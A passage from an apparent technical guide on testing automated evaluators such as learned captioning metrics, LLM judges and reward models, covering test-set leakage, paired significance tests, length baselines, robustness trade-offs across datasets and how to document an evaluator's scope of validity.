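| 5 | 38.7 | 28.3 | 10.4 |

On all the other test samples, every version stayed within half a point throughout. A model that merely lacked useful data should not fall further behind with each pass on exactly the samples the other model was trained on. The last row compares only one run of each kind, but the gap was already clear by the third epoch, where there were eight runs of one kind and three of the other.

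The table also shows why a single published score can be misleading. Pearl's training script keeps the epoch with the best validation score, but that score varied by at most half a point within a run. Small fluctuations therefore determined which epoch the script kept and how many points the final metric was inflated by.

Pearl probably gained more than DENEB for two reasons. Spica stores a duplicated pair once for each person who rated it, 6.4 times on average, while Nebula stores it once with the mean rating. Models also differ in how much they can memorise. Zhang and colleagues measured memorisation by dividing the training images into five parts and training five models, each without one part. For each sample, they compared the model that had not seen it with the four that had. A simple linear model gained about 2 points from the duplicates in either training set. A three-layer neural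 network gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's.

The share of duplicated samples is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. A designer can use it to recognize that a test is unsafe, but can measure the inflation only by retraining.

On samples whose image, but not caption, was in Spica's training set, Pearl gained only 0.07 points. This is weak evidence that sharing images is harmless, because 84% of those samples had the lowest human score. Most pairs of them were therefore tied, and τ could hardly change whatever the metric did. Among the 958 samples with higher human scores, the gain was 2.6 points, similar to the 2.2 on unseen images, though both intervals were wide.

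### Two abilities inside one correlation

About a quarter of the samples in the recent test sets have the lowest score, mostly because the caption belongs to a different picture. Recognising those captions is much easier than ranking the reasonable ones, but Kendall's τ combines both abilities into one number.

The combination can be worked out exactly. Zhang and colleagues use a version of τ that allows for tied human scores:

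τ = (C − D) · 2m / (n² · (m − 1))

Here n is the number of samples, m the number of score levels, C the number of pairs that the metric orders as people do, and D the number it orders the other way. Let p be the share of samples with the lowest score. There are three sorts of pair:

- Two lowest-score samples are tied in the human ratings, so they add nothing to C or D.
- A lowest-score sample and a better one form p(1 − p)n² pairs. The chance that the metric orders such a pair correctly is its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. These pairs add p(1 − p)n² · (2 · AUC − 1) to C − D.
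- Two better samples contribute according to the metric's τ on the better samples alone, written τ_A. That τ has m − 1 levels and (1 − p)n samples.

Substituting these into the formula for m = 5 gives

τ = 2.5 · p(1 − p) · (2 · AUC − 1) + 0.9375 · (1 − p)² · τ_A

Both weights depend on p, a property of the dataset, and not on the metric. Suppose one evaluator has a detection AUC of 0.96 and a ranking τ of 0.35, and another has a lower AUC (0.90) but a higher τ (0.40). The table shows the sum of the detection and ranking terms for each evaluator.

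| Share with the lowest score | Better detector | Better ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.431 + 0.185 = 0.616 | 0.375 + 0.211 = 0.586 |
| 5% | 0.109 + 0.296 = 0.405 | 0.095 + 0.338 = 0.433 |

The better detector's correlation drops from about 0.62 on the first dataset to 0.41 on the second, though its abilities have not changed. Someone who saw only the overall correlations would report a transfer gap of about 0.21. The ranking of the two evaluators also reverses, so a designer who chose between them using the first dataset would pick the wrong one for the second.

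On the Polaris test set, detection accounts for about 70% of the best metric's τ. On Flickr8k-CF, an older benchmark where 88% of samples have the lowest score, it accounts for 97%. Detection is also nearly saturated. Excluding metrics that only count overlapping words, every ranked metric has an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97 on Polaris, while their ranking scores range from 20 to 33. Even comparing the caption's text with human captions, without looking at the image, could separate the samples whose only rating was the lowest from the rest with an AUC of 0.98.

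*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined a finding about machine translation metrics from the 2019 WMT task. Leading metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across many translation systems, but the correlations were much lower among only the few best systems, and some were negative for the top four. The metrics were therefore weakest at comparing good systems, which is the comparison developers usually need to make.

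Detection is still important. For a filter that has to stop the worst outputs, AUC is the relevant metric and τ_A hardly matters. A designer should report both and weigh them by how the evaluator will be used.

### Comparing evaluators on the same items

Two evaluators tested on the same items share most of the chance variation in their scores, because an easy set of items raises both scores. A paired test removes this shared variation by analyzing the difference between the two scores on each item.

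Suppose two judges evaluate the same 500 independent items. They are both right or both wrong on 465, judge A alone is right on 25, and judge B alone is right on 10. Only the 35 items on which one judge is right and the other wrong help show which judge is better. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur 1.7% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. Treating the results as separate samples ignores the pairing and compares only the totals, 425 correct for A and 410 for B. That 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

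To compare two metrics' correlations, Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the metrics' scores many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. In their simulations, it detected true differences more often than a paired bootstrap did. Zhang and colleagues used the paired bootstrap, resampling whole images and recalculating the difference between two metrics each time. Because they compared hundreds of pairs of metrics, they also applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows.

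They then ranked 33 captioning metrics again, using only versions trained without samples from the test set. On Polaris, the deduplicated version of Pearl came 12th. The version trained with duplicates would have come first, ahead of every ranked metric in 99.8% of the bootstrap draws. General vision-language models, prompted as judges and given human reference captions, took the top three places on all three recent test sets, though on Nebula, the smallest set, the differences between them and four other metrics were not statistically significant. Rigel, a fine-tuned judge, came first on the three older benchmarks. It can't be ranked on the recent sets because its only public version was trained on the full Spica data.

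The order of the three learned regression metrics, Polos, DENEB and Pearl, was mostly noise on the newer data. Only one of nine paired comparisons among them was significant on the recent sets, and the leader changed from set to set. On the older benchmarks, eight of nine were significant and Pearl always came first. The recent sets have up to 26,000 samples, but many of these are repeated ratings and obvious mismatches. Polaris has only 539 pairs of captions for the same image that people scored differently, compared with 14,605 in the older Flickr8k-Expert.

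Some doubts remain about the judges' lead. Nobody outside the companies that built the judges knows whether their training data included the images and reference captions, although it is less likely to have included the ratings. The results also depend on small technical choices, such as how the software reads a judge's score. On Flickr8k-Expert, changing this moved one judge's result by 2.4 to 3.0 points, more than the gap between some of the judges.

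### Baselines that ought to fail

The re-ranking included a deliberately simple linear model, fitted to the ratings using features from an existing image-and-text model. It came fourth on all three recent test sets, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Part of its advantage came from newer features. When it used the same features as Polos, the tests detected no difference between the two on those sets, so Polos's more elaborate design had no measurable benefit there.

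A cruder baseline can reveal that the test is faulty. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) tested judges that look for defects in short descriptions of database code by comparing them with the code. Their benchmark has 494 pairs covering 19 kinds of quality check, with half of the pairs held out. The baseline does not use the code. It labels a description defective if it has fewer characters than a threshold, which they fitted separately for each kind of check on the half that was not held out.

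| Evaluator | Defective descriptions flagged (of 190) | Clean descriptions passed (of 57) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 188 | 43 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 189 | 45 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 35 | 0.81 |
| Length threshold | 182 | 46 | 0.88 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, so an evaluator that flags everything gets 0.50. McNemar tests found no significant difference between any judge and the length rule. For example, DeepSeek was right on 19 descriptions that the rule got wrong, and the rule was right on 13 that DeepSeek got wrong (p = 0.38).

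The rule works because many of the benchmark's defects were made by removing information from good descriptions, which shortened them. Length was less useful when the defect was an invented detail. On the check for hallucinated entities, the rule passed three of six clean descriptions, while every judge passed all six.

This is evidence about the benchmark more than about the judges. The judges usually named the right type of defect (84% to 92% of defective cases) and quoted text overlapping the labelled passage (92% to 93% of cases with a labelled passage), which a character count can't do. But their detection accuracy isn't evidence that they read the code, since a rule that ignores the code does as well. Nor does the failure to find a difference prove that the judges and the rule are equally accurate. With 57 clean descriptions, the test could miss a moderate difference, and the pooled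 comparison hides that Claude wrongly flagged 11 more clean descriptions than the rule did.

Length is a strong baseline elsewhere too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated methods for detecting false statements by language models and found that the average length of several answers matched or beat some sophisticated detectors on multiple datasets.

Other useful baselines lack the information the task requires. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined control metrics from the 2024 WMT task. One received only the source sentence, so it gave every translation of that sentence the same score. With scores pooled across all sentences, its correlation with human ratings still placed it 13th of 26 metrics, because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. Among translations of the same sentence, its correlation was zero.

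Comparing within a question does not remove every shortcut. Another control, like the one in the 2025 task, received only the translation. It ranked sixth under a standard measure of pairwise agreement within sentences, but 16th under a measure proposed by Dilanni and Deutsch that gives more weight to large differences in quality.

### A procedure

1. Check for duplicates by content. Compare the inputs and outputs themselves, not file names or identifiers, and search for near-copies as well. If an evaluator has trained on part of the test set, retrain it without those samples or leave it out of the ranking. For judges, also check that labels can't leak through the prompt. Grynets and colleagues found that their original record names contained the answers. They replaced the names, planted a unique marker in every label field and confirmed that it never reached the judge.

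2. Hold out whole groups. Keep every answer to a question on the same side of the split, and reserve some systems entirely. If the evaluator will face a new kind of task, reserve a dataset for that too. Choose the groups before tuning and score them once.

3. Include a simple baseline, and fit any threshold it needs on the tuning data. Length is nearly free. A baseline that sees only part of the input is better still, since it can't succeed by doing the task. If it matches the evaluator, build a test on which it fails, for example by matching good and bad outputs for length.

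4. Report each group separately. Give results for old and new questions, old and new systems, and each dataset, with the number of questions and systems behind each figure. Where many outputs share the lowest score, give the detection AUC and the ranking τ instead of only their combination. Name the people who supplied the labels.

5. Compare evaluators with paired tests, resampling whole questions, and systems too if the claim is about new systems. Include the tuned evaluator's own untuned version in the comparison. Correct for the number of comparisons, including those that nobody plans to publish. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample whole groups and apply Holm's correction to every pair.

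## Whether fit to one dataset must cost robustness elsewhere

Tuning an evaluator further can change its accuracy in three ways. In overfitting, accuracy falls even on held-out data from the tuning set's own source (home data). In specialisation, accuracy rises on home data and falls elsewhere. In the third case, accuracy rises on both, without the trade-off between robustness and fit that people often describe.

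All three appear in the results of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models, which are trained metrics that developers use to select another model's outputs or to train that model. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the labels in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between responses. They then used it to label more pairs from the same dataset and trained a larger Llama model on those labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each of four versions of the larger model chose the preferred response.

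| Training of the larger model | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, three epochs | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Plain, stopped early | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Rewarded for confident predictions | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Stopping the plain training early gave better results on all three datasets, so the rest of the training was overfitting, though the gain on HelpSteer3 is about as small as the variation between runs. The plain version also specialised. Compared with the version rewarded for confidence, it is 3.8 points better on HelpSteer3 but 6.6 and 2.8 points worse on the other two datasets. ANCHOR, which penalises the model for moving its internal representations far from those it started with, does better than both versions on every dataset, so higher accuracy on HelpSteer3 does not have to mean lower accuracy on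 other data.

Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on unseen questions but still outperformed their untuned base models there, so the loss alone isn't overfitting by this definition.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Learning theory helps to explain when one evaluator can do well on two sources. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove a bound for classifiers, which covers any evaluator h that returns pass or fail:

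ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the evaluator's error rate on the dataset it was tuned to, and ε_T(h) is its error rate elsewhere. The other two terms depend on the class of evaluators being considered, such as every possible setting of one model's weights.

- d(S, T) measures how different the two sources look to that class. Any two evaluators disagree on some share of the home outputs and some share of the others, and d is twice the largest difference between those shares that any pair produces.
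- λ is the lowest total error, home plus elsewhere, that any single evaluator in the class can achieve. (It is unrelated to the combination weight λ in KnowU-Bench.)

An evaluator's error on another dataset is at most the sum of its error on the dataset it was tuned to, a term for how much the two datasets differ, and a term for the error that even the best single evaluator would make across both.

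The proof compares h with h*, the evaluator with the lowest total error. Elsewhere, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement elsewhere is at most ½ · d higher than on the tuning dataset, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose ½ · d is 0.15 and λ is 0.10, and tuning cuts the home error from 20% to 10%. The upper bound on the error elsewhere falls from 45% to 35%. The actual error elsewhere could have risen from 18% to 30% or fallen from 18% to 12%. Both changes are consistent with the bound because it limits the error only from above, so it neither rules out a loss elsewhere nor implies one.

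Low error on one dataset forces high error on the other only when λ is large. By definition, no evaluator in the class can have errors on the two datasets that add up to less than λ. If λ is 0.30, an evaluator with a 5% error on the tuning dataset must have an error of at least 25% on the other. Even then, an evaluator with errors of 20% and 30% has room to improve on both.

Conflicting labels can make λ large. If two groups of annotators give opposite labels to 30% of the same outputs, any evaluator is wrong about each of those outputs under one standard or the other, so its two error rates must add up to at least 30%. The disagreement between SummEval's expert and crowdworker ratings comes close to this case. Unlike more training, specifying which standard the evaluator should apply can remove the conflict, because the evaluator can then give the same output a different verdict under each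 standard.

The bound is more useful for reasoning than for certifying a judge. Designers can estimate d from unlabelled outputs by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, but they can't use those outputs to estimate λ, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls a nonestimable term. Estimating d from a sample also adds an allowance for chance to the bound. For a class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 1,000 and 10,000 outputs from each source, that allowance alone is about 5.6, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

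### What general judges miss

General judges can beat specialised metrics, as they did in the re-ranking of captioning metrics, but they aren't tuned to where a particular team draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including safety, hallucination and the correct use of tool parameters. For each labelled response, a language model wrote a close variant that should get the opposite label, and another model checked it. The two responses should otherwise be alike, so training on such pairs directs the judge towards whatever decides the label.

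The untuned model had an average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over both classes) of 74.5. Tuning on single responses raised this to 87.9, and adding the pairs raised it to 90.4. The best of three much larger general models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6 and beat the tuned judges on only one criterion, tool parameters.

That is a good argument for tuning if the judge will be used only on data like its training data. However, all the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, so part of the 11.8-point lead over Gemini may come from features of those datasets. The general models also received no labelled examples, and including a few in their prompts might have closed some of the gap.

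Le and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much local labels improve accuracy on a new dataset. A Llama model trained on human labels from Anthropic Helpful was 72.6% accurate on that dataset, while the same model trained on HelpSteer3 or UltraFeedback was 61.0% or 64.7% accurate, respectively. Across all their pairs of datasets, accuracy averaged 5.22 points lower after training on a different dataset than after training on the target. This gap doesn't measure damage done by tuning, because the baseline is a model tuned on the target rather than an untuned one.

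### Fitting with few labels

Most teams can't label thousands of outputs. *AutoMetrics*, by Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a system that fits an evaluator to fewer than 100 human labels. A language model first writes 17 candidate judges for the task. The system picks the 30 most relevant candidates from these and a bank of 48 existing metrics, then fits a regression that predicts the human labels from their scores. It keeps the five with the largest weights and refits the regression. The generated judges are meant to give better outputs higher scores, so the system drops any that have a negative weight.

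The table compares the result with a judge that received only the instructions originally given to human annotators. The figures are Kendall's τ with human labels on held-out items.

| Task | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
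| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel planning | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception, travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, had only 37 training examples, and its results varied a lot between runs. Ryan and colleagues report that the largest gain was 33.4%, on product descriptions, although the correlations for Qwen3-32B imply about 40%. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels on the three datasets where they varied the number of labels.

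None of these results measures transfer, because the system fitted its regression to labels from each dataset before testing on it. Ryan and colleagues call the last three tasks "out-of-distribution", but they mean that the metrics in the bank were not designed for those tasks.

Another of their experiments gives a reason to worry about transfer. They took 25 airline tasks from τ-bench, ran an agent eight times on each, and fitted metrics to the 200 recorded runs. Two of the five selected metrics had negative weights, so the system dropped them. Ryan and colleagues warn that generating more synthetic data from a few sources can produce metrics that reflect artefacts of the dataset instead of the quality of the system being evaluated. In such cases, the number of examples overstates how much information they contain. If results on the same task correlate at 0.8, for example, 200 runs of 25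 tasks are about as informative as 30 independent runs.

The three remaining metrics were still useful for other tasks in the same domain. An optimiser that used them to improve the agent raised its success rate on 25 other airline tasks from 60% to 72%. With the benchmark's true scores, the optimiser raised it to 68%, which is not clearly different from 72%. But the metrics did worse when run with a different model from the one used to create them, so Ryan and colleagues recommend refitting them after a change of model.

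A more restrained approach is to keep a judge's detailed assessments and refit only their weights. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that they often agreed about the attributes of two responses even when they chose different winners. Changing the weights on those attributes brought judges closer to a target set of labels without retraining them, especially when labels were scarce. If datasets differ mostly in how much people care about each attribute, a team can refit the weights for each dataset. The programs in PAJAMA similarly transferred well after refitting.

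### Learned rules and a clinical judge

Scoring rules can also be fitted to one dataset, and people can read them. In *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, Meng and Mao (2025) used 200 labelled examples per task to search for such rules. Each rule is a list of aspects, such as organisation or word choice, with a rubric for each. The search adds aspects, then makes their rubrics stricter or more lenient, favouring changes that bring a model's scores closer to human scores.

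On student essays, putting the learned rules in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its agreement with human graders from 0.286 to 0.316, and training the model to apply the rules raised it to 0.379. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. For summaries, the rank correlation rose from 0.401 to 0.456 with the rules in the prompt and to 0.466 with training. On star ratings for product reviews, adding the rules to the prompt made almost no difference.

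The same model did much worse after ordinary fine-tuning than with no tuning, with agreement of 0.017 on held-out essays and a correlation of 0.168 on summaries. Severe overfitting could explain this, but so could a badly configured training run. Distinguishing the two would require the model's scores on its training data.

Some evidence suggests that the essay rules describe a grading standard and not just the sample. The search chose five of ten candidate aspects, and all five were among the six in the human grading guide, which would happen by chance 2.4% of the time. However, the prompt that generated the candidates already named those six, which helped the search. Meng and Mao tested the rules only on the datasets they came from, and they expect the method to work poorly where people don't share one standard.

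The standard a judge has to match can be specific to one setting. For *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, which presents a judge for medical training, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected 2,302 messages that students at the University of Cincinnati wrote to simulated patients. Seven experts rated each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the case. In one example, a message that insults the patient counts as unprofessional and irrelevant but "mostly safe". A general judge would have no basis for predicting that these experts would rate an insult this way.

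The tuned judge matched the experts' majority label 82% to 84% of the time on each criterion. Zheng and colleagues report that it did better than prompting alone or always choosing the most common label, but without figures for either, it's hard to tell how much tuning contributed.

The random split also made the test easier, because it put messages about the same simulated cases in both the training and test sets. The judge reads only the student's message, although whether a message is a distraction depends on the conversation before it. It must rely on the wording alone, which may work for the cases in this system but fail for new ones. Messages from another medical school, or from cases kept out of training, would test this.

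### Training that helps in both places

The clearest evidence against a forced trade-off comes from judges that share a base model and training data but were trained with different methods. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on about 33,500 examples from six datasets. All the examples required a verdict on a single image. They then tested the judges on a benchmark in which they had to choose which of two images was safer or matched a description better. The table gives macro-F1.

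| Judge | Safety, one image (home) | Safety, two images | Text match, one image (home) | Text match, two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 72.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 82.3 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 60.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the judge's safety score by 17 points in its training format but lowered it by 24 in the new format. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for reasoning first and then reaching the right verdict, improved both scores. However, it scored 4 points lower than supervised fine-tuning in the training format, so a team that will only judge single images might still prefer supervised fine-tuning.

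Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with teaching the judge the logic of the task. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of reasoning before the verdict, which might also have helped a judge trained in another way. Mixing tasks can't explain the difference between the two judges, since both trained on the same mixture. Compared with training a separate judge for each task, mixing raised the supervised judge's score on four of the six home tasks and lowered it slightly on the other two.

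Mixing in other data can work better if they supply what the home data lack. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, examined HPSv3, a reward model for image generators. It predicts human preferences between images 10.2 points better than the general model it was built from, but it is 12.9 points worse on tests of counting, spatial relations and other visual understanding. Su and colleagues blame the training pairs, which show two images for one prompt. The images often differ in style as well as content, so a model can learn to pick the prettier one regardless of whether it matches the prompt.

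They added pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect description, so that style couldn't reveal the answer. They report that training on the mixture improved both visual understanding and preference prediction. When the new reward model chose the best of several generated images, results on a test of complex prompts were 4.0% better on average. This is good evidence that the original loss was avoidable. But the added pairs came from the same kind of visual task as the tests, so the tests were no longer fully outside the kind of data used in training, and the gain may not extend to a third kind.

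Ben-David and colleagues also studied training data in which only a few labels come from the target dataset and the rest come from another. They minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two datasets, and found that the best weight depends on how much the datasets differ and how many labels each has. On a sentiment classification problem, an intermediate weight beat both using either dataset alone and weighting every example equally.

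Evaluators trained on broad data may also need less local tuning. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) trained evaluators on 2.5 million examples covering five kinds of evaluation task, then adapted them to code with little further training. Singh and colleagues gave their much narrower judges an extra pass on new responses, with mixed results.

Even a small change to the training objective can improve robustness. In *reWordBench* (2025), a reward model trained to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase also became more robust to kinds of rewriting that it had not trained on. ANCHOR also changes the objective, and its advantage extends beyond HelpSteer3. Across six datasets and two model families, it beat plain training in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On other datasets, it was better in 18 of 24 cases, worse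 in five and tied in one. In one of the five, a Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the smaller model that supervised it. A Qwen model trained directly on the human labels also fell short, at 58.4%, so noisy labels don't explain the failure.

A designer can't tell from accuracy on the original dataset which of these outcomes to expect. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two ways of scoring responses with a language model. The first uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good, and the second uses the probability the model assigns to the response itself. On the original dataset, they were 97.9% and 97.2% accurate. When the wording of the responses changed, the first fell to 91.8% and the second to 51.5%. On a different domain both were poor, at 56.3%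 and 51.7%.

### Averaging old and new weights

Another way to limit specialisation is to average the weights of the tuned model with those of its base:

θ = α · θ_tuned + (1 − α) · θ_base

Research on image models in 2021 and 2022 made this idea popular. Fine-tuning could distort features that a model needed on unfamiliar images, and averaging often restored much of the lost robustness with little or no loss of performance on the fine-tuning dataset. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the many variants.

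The results for evaluators are less encouraging. Su and colleagues tested the full range of mixtures of a preference-tuned reward model and its base. No mixture predicted preferences better than the tuned model, and visual understanding was worse than linear interpolation between the two models would predict, with the largest shortfall in mixtures close to the base. In Le and colleagues' HelpSteer3 experiment, setting α to 0.75 lowered the plain model's score by 0.3 points on the dataset it was tuned to and raised it by 2.7 and 0.5 points elsewhere. Smaller values of α made the model worse on both the tuning dataset and the others, and averaging did even worse with a Qwen model.

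Averaging the weights of two specialised judges isn't reliable either. Zangooei and colleagues merged a judge trained on single responses with one trained on pairs. The merged judge was worse than the single-response judge on four of six criteria, even with the best mixing ratio for each criterion. They attribute this to merging moving every weight by the same fraction, whereas training on both kinds of data at once can move each weight as far as is useful. They expect merging to do better when the two judges learned from unrelated data, because averaging then cancels some of their errors.

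*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) merged a customer-support specialist with its base model, and the preferred mixing weight α depended on how much each task mattered. When no mixture is best at every task, the designer has to decide how much each one matters.

### Choosing between two evaluators

Suppose a designer has two evaluators. A is 85% accurate at home and 62% elsewhere, while B is 76% accurate at home and 74% elsewhere. If a share x of the use is at home, A is more accurate on average when

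0.85x + 0.62(1 − x) > 0.76x + 0.74(1 − x)

This simplifies to 0.21x > 0.12, so A is better on average only if more than about 57% of use is at home. The last column of the table shows the results if the pipeline sends home outputs to A and all others to B.

| Share of use at home | A alone | B alone | A at home, B elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71.2% | 74.8% | 78.4% |
| 57% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 80.3% |
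| 80% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 82.8% |

Using both evaluators is more accurate than using either alone, whatever the share of home outputs, provided the pipeline can identify those outputs. If it sends one output in ten to the wrong evaluator, and those outputs are no harder than the rest, it is still about 79% accurate at the break-even point. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a predictor of which judges will be reliable on each item. In a test of relevance on three sources, the predictor's choice of judges beat fixed panels and single judges on every source, even though it had not been trained on that source.

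The break-even point is sensitive to accuracy elsewhere, which is usually the least certain of the four figures. If A's true accuracy elsewhere were 67% instead of 62%, the break-even point would fall from 57% to 44%.

Average accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice when the evaluator's job is to compare systems. Suppose A's tuning set came from system P, so P's outputs are home data and system Q's are not. P and Q are each right 60% of the time, and 70% of the outputs come from P. On average, A is 78.1% accurate and B is 75.4%, so A looks like the better evaluator.

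A's errors on P might cancel out, so that P's measured pass rate is 60%. But A is wrong about 38% of Q's outputs, and most of those errors could be rejections of correct answers in an unfamiliar style. If A wrongly rejects 30% of Q's outputs and wrongly accepts 8%, Q's measured pass rate is 60 − 30 + 8 = 38%. P then appears to be 22 points better than an equally good system. If B's errors are balanced on both systems, B gives each a pass rate of 60% and correctly scores them as equal, despite its lower average accuracy.

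## How to state where a metric is valid

A team may know that its evaluator is reliable on one system's outputs and unreliable on another's, but the people who use the scores usually weren't there for the tests. A scope statement tells them. It is a short document, kept with the evaluator, that sets out its scope of validity. It should contain:

- The quality measured, and related qualities that the score leaves out.
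- The tasks and languages in the test.
- The systems and output styles in the test. The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful responses once they were retold as stories, so "tested on harmful responses" would be too broad.
- The source of the labels, including who gave them, under what instructions, and how the team merged them. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers gave very different pictures of the same judge.
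- The versions of the judge model, prompt, parser and thresholds.
- Both error rates for each group of outputs, with intervals.
- The permitted uses.
- Known failures, including any that the team has decided not to fix.
- The events after which someone has to test the evaluator again.

The permitted uses need the most thought because each depends on different evidence. An evaluator can easily be good enough for ranking systems but not for any other use, since ranking tolerates many errors as long as they affect each system about equally. Reporting an absolute pass rate requires known error rates or fresh labels. For a release decision, the most important evidence is usually how often the evaluator passes bad outputs. Training a system on the score requires labels on outputs from a system already optimised for that score.

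### Conditions of use in older fields

Metrology, the science of measurement, attaches such limits to the instrument. JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold during measurement for an instrument to perform as designed. These conditions generally give intervals for the quantity being measured and for any influence quantity, which affects the reading but isn't what the instrument is meant to measure. On a shop scale, the weight of the goods is the measured quantity and the temperature is an influence quantity. A definition from legal metrology, OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022), adds that the instrument's errors are meant to stay below a specified maximum within the stated ranges.

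For a judge, the influence quantities include the length of an answer, its format, its language and the model that wrote it.

Pharmaceutical chemistry has more detailed rules. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) covers the laboratory methods that companies use to test medicines. A company writes down the method's purpose and the pass criteria before the validation study begins. It then has to establish the range of results within which the method is accurate and precise enough. For a method that measures a product's active ingredient, this range is usually 80% to 120% of the declared content. It extends beyond the limits for an acceptable batch so that the laboratory can also measure bad batches correctly. Evaluators need the same margin. If people accepted about 75% of the outputs in every test sample, the test doesn't show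 how the evaluator will score a system that is right 30% of the time.

Several of the guideline's other requirements also carry over to evaluators:

- Robustness testing means deliberately varying the settings of the procedure, such as a flow rate. (This is narrower than robustness as used here, which concerns changes in the data.) For a judge, the equivalent is to reword the prompt or swap the order of two answers.
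- A laboratory can add known impurities to a sample and check that the result doesn't change. The guideline calls this property specificity, in yet another sense of the word. A team could add policy keywords to a wrong explanation and check that the judge still rejects it.
- When a statistical model converts instrument readings into results, the reference method used to check it should perform at least as well as the model is expected to. By that standard, labels from people who often disagree can't certify a highly accurate judge.
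- Moving a method to another laboratory calls for partial or full revalidation, a comparison on representative samples, or a justification for doing neither.

The analogy only partly holds, because model families can't be ordered on a scale as concentrations can. A chemist can prepare a sample at any concentration, and if a method works at 80%, 100% and 120%, it very probably works at 90%. But an evaluator's success on outputs from two model families is weak evidence that it will work on a third. No one has a complete list of the influence quantities for a judge, either. A scope statement should therefore list the conditions tested and state that the evaluator's validity under other conditions is unknown.

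Adequacy also depends on the decision, as with the toxicity and brand-fit checks. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The draft sets out seven steps, in which a company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate. The amount of evidence should match the risk. The draft covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, but the reasoning applies equally well to a judge. Using a judge to compare nightly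 builds that an engineer will review anyway is a different context of use from relying on it alone to decide whether to release a product.

Educational testing divides responsibility for validity between test developers and users. The 2014 edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published jointly by three American professional associations, asks developers to state how they intend people to interpret and use the scores, and for which population. Developers should also warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has validated. Anyone who uses the scores in a new way has to justify that use. Under the same rule, a team that used a judge built for ranking to approve releases would have to justify the new use.

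### What AI documentation asks about the evaluator

The best-known form of documentation in AI is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and its performance for different groups of people, but barely covers the evaluator. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out that model cards report metrics without any structured account of how they were obtained or what assumptions they rely on.

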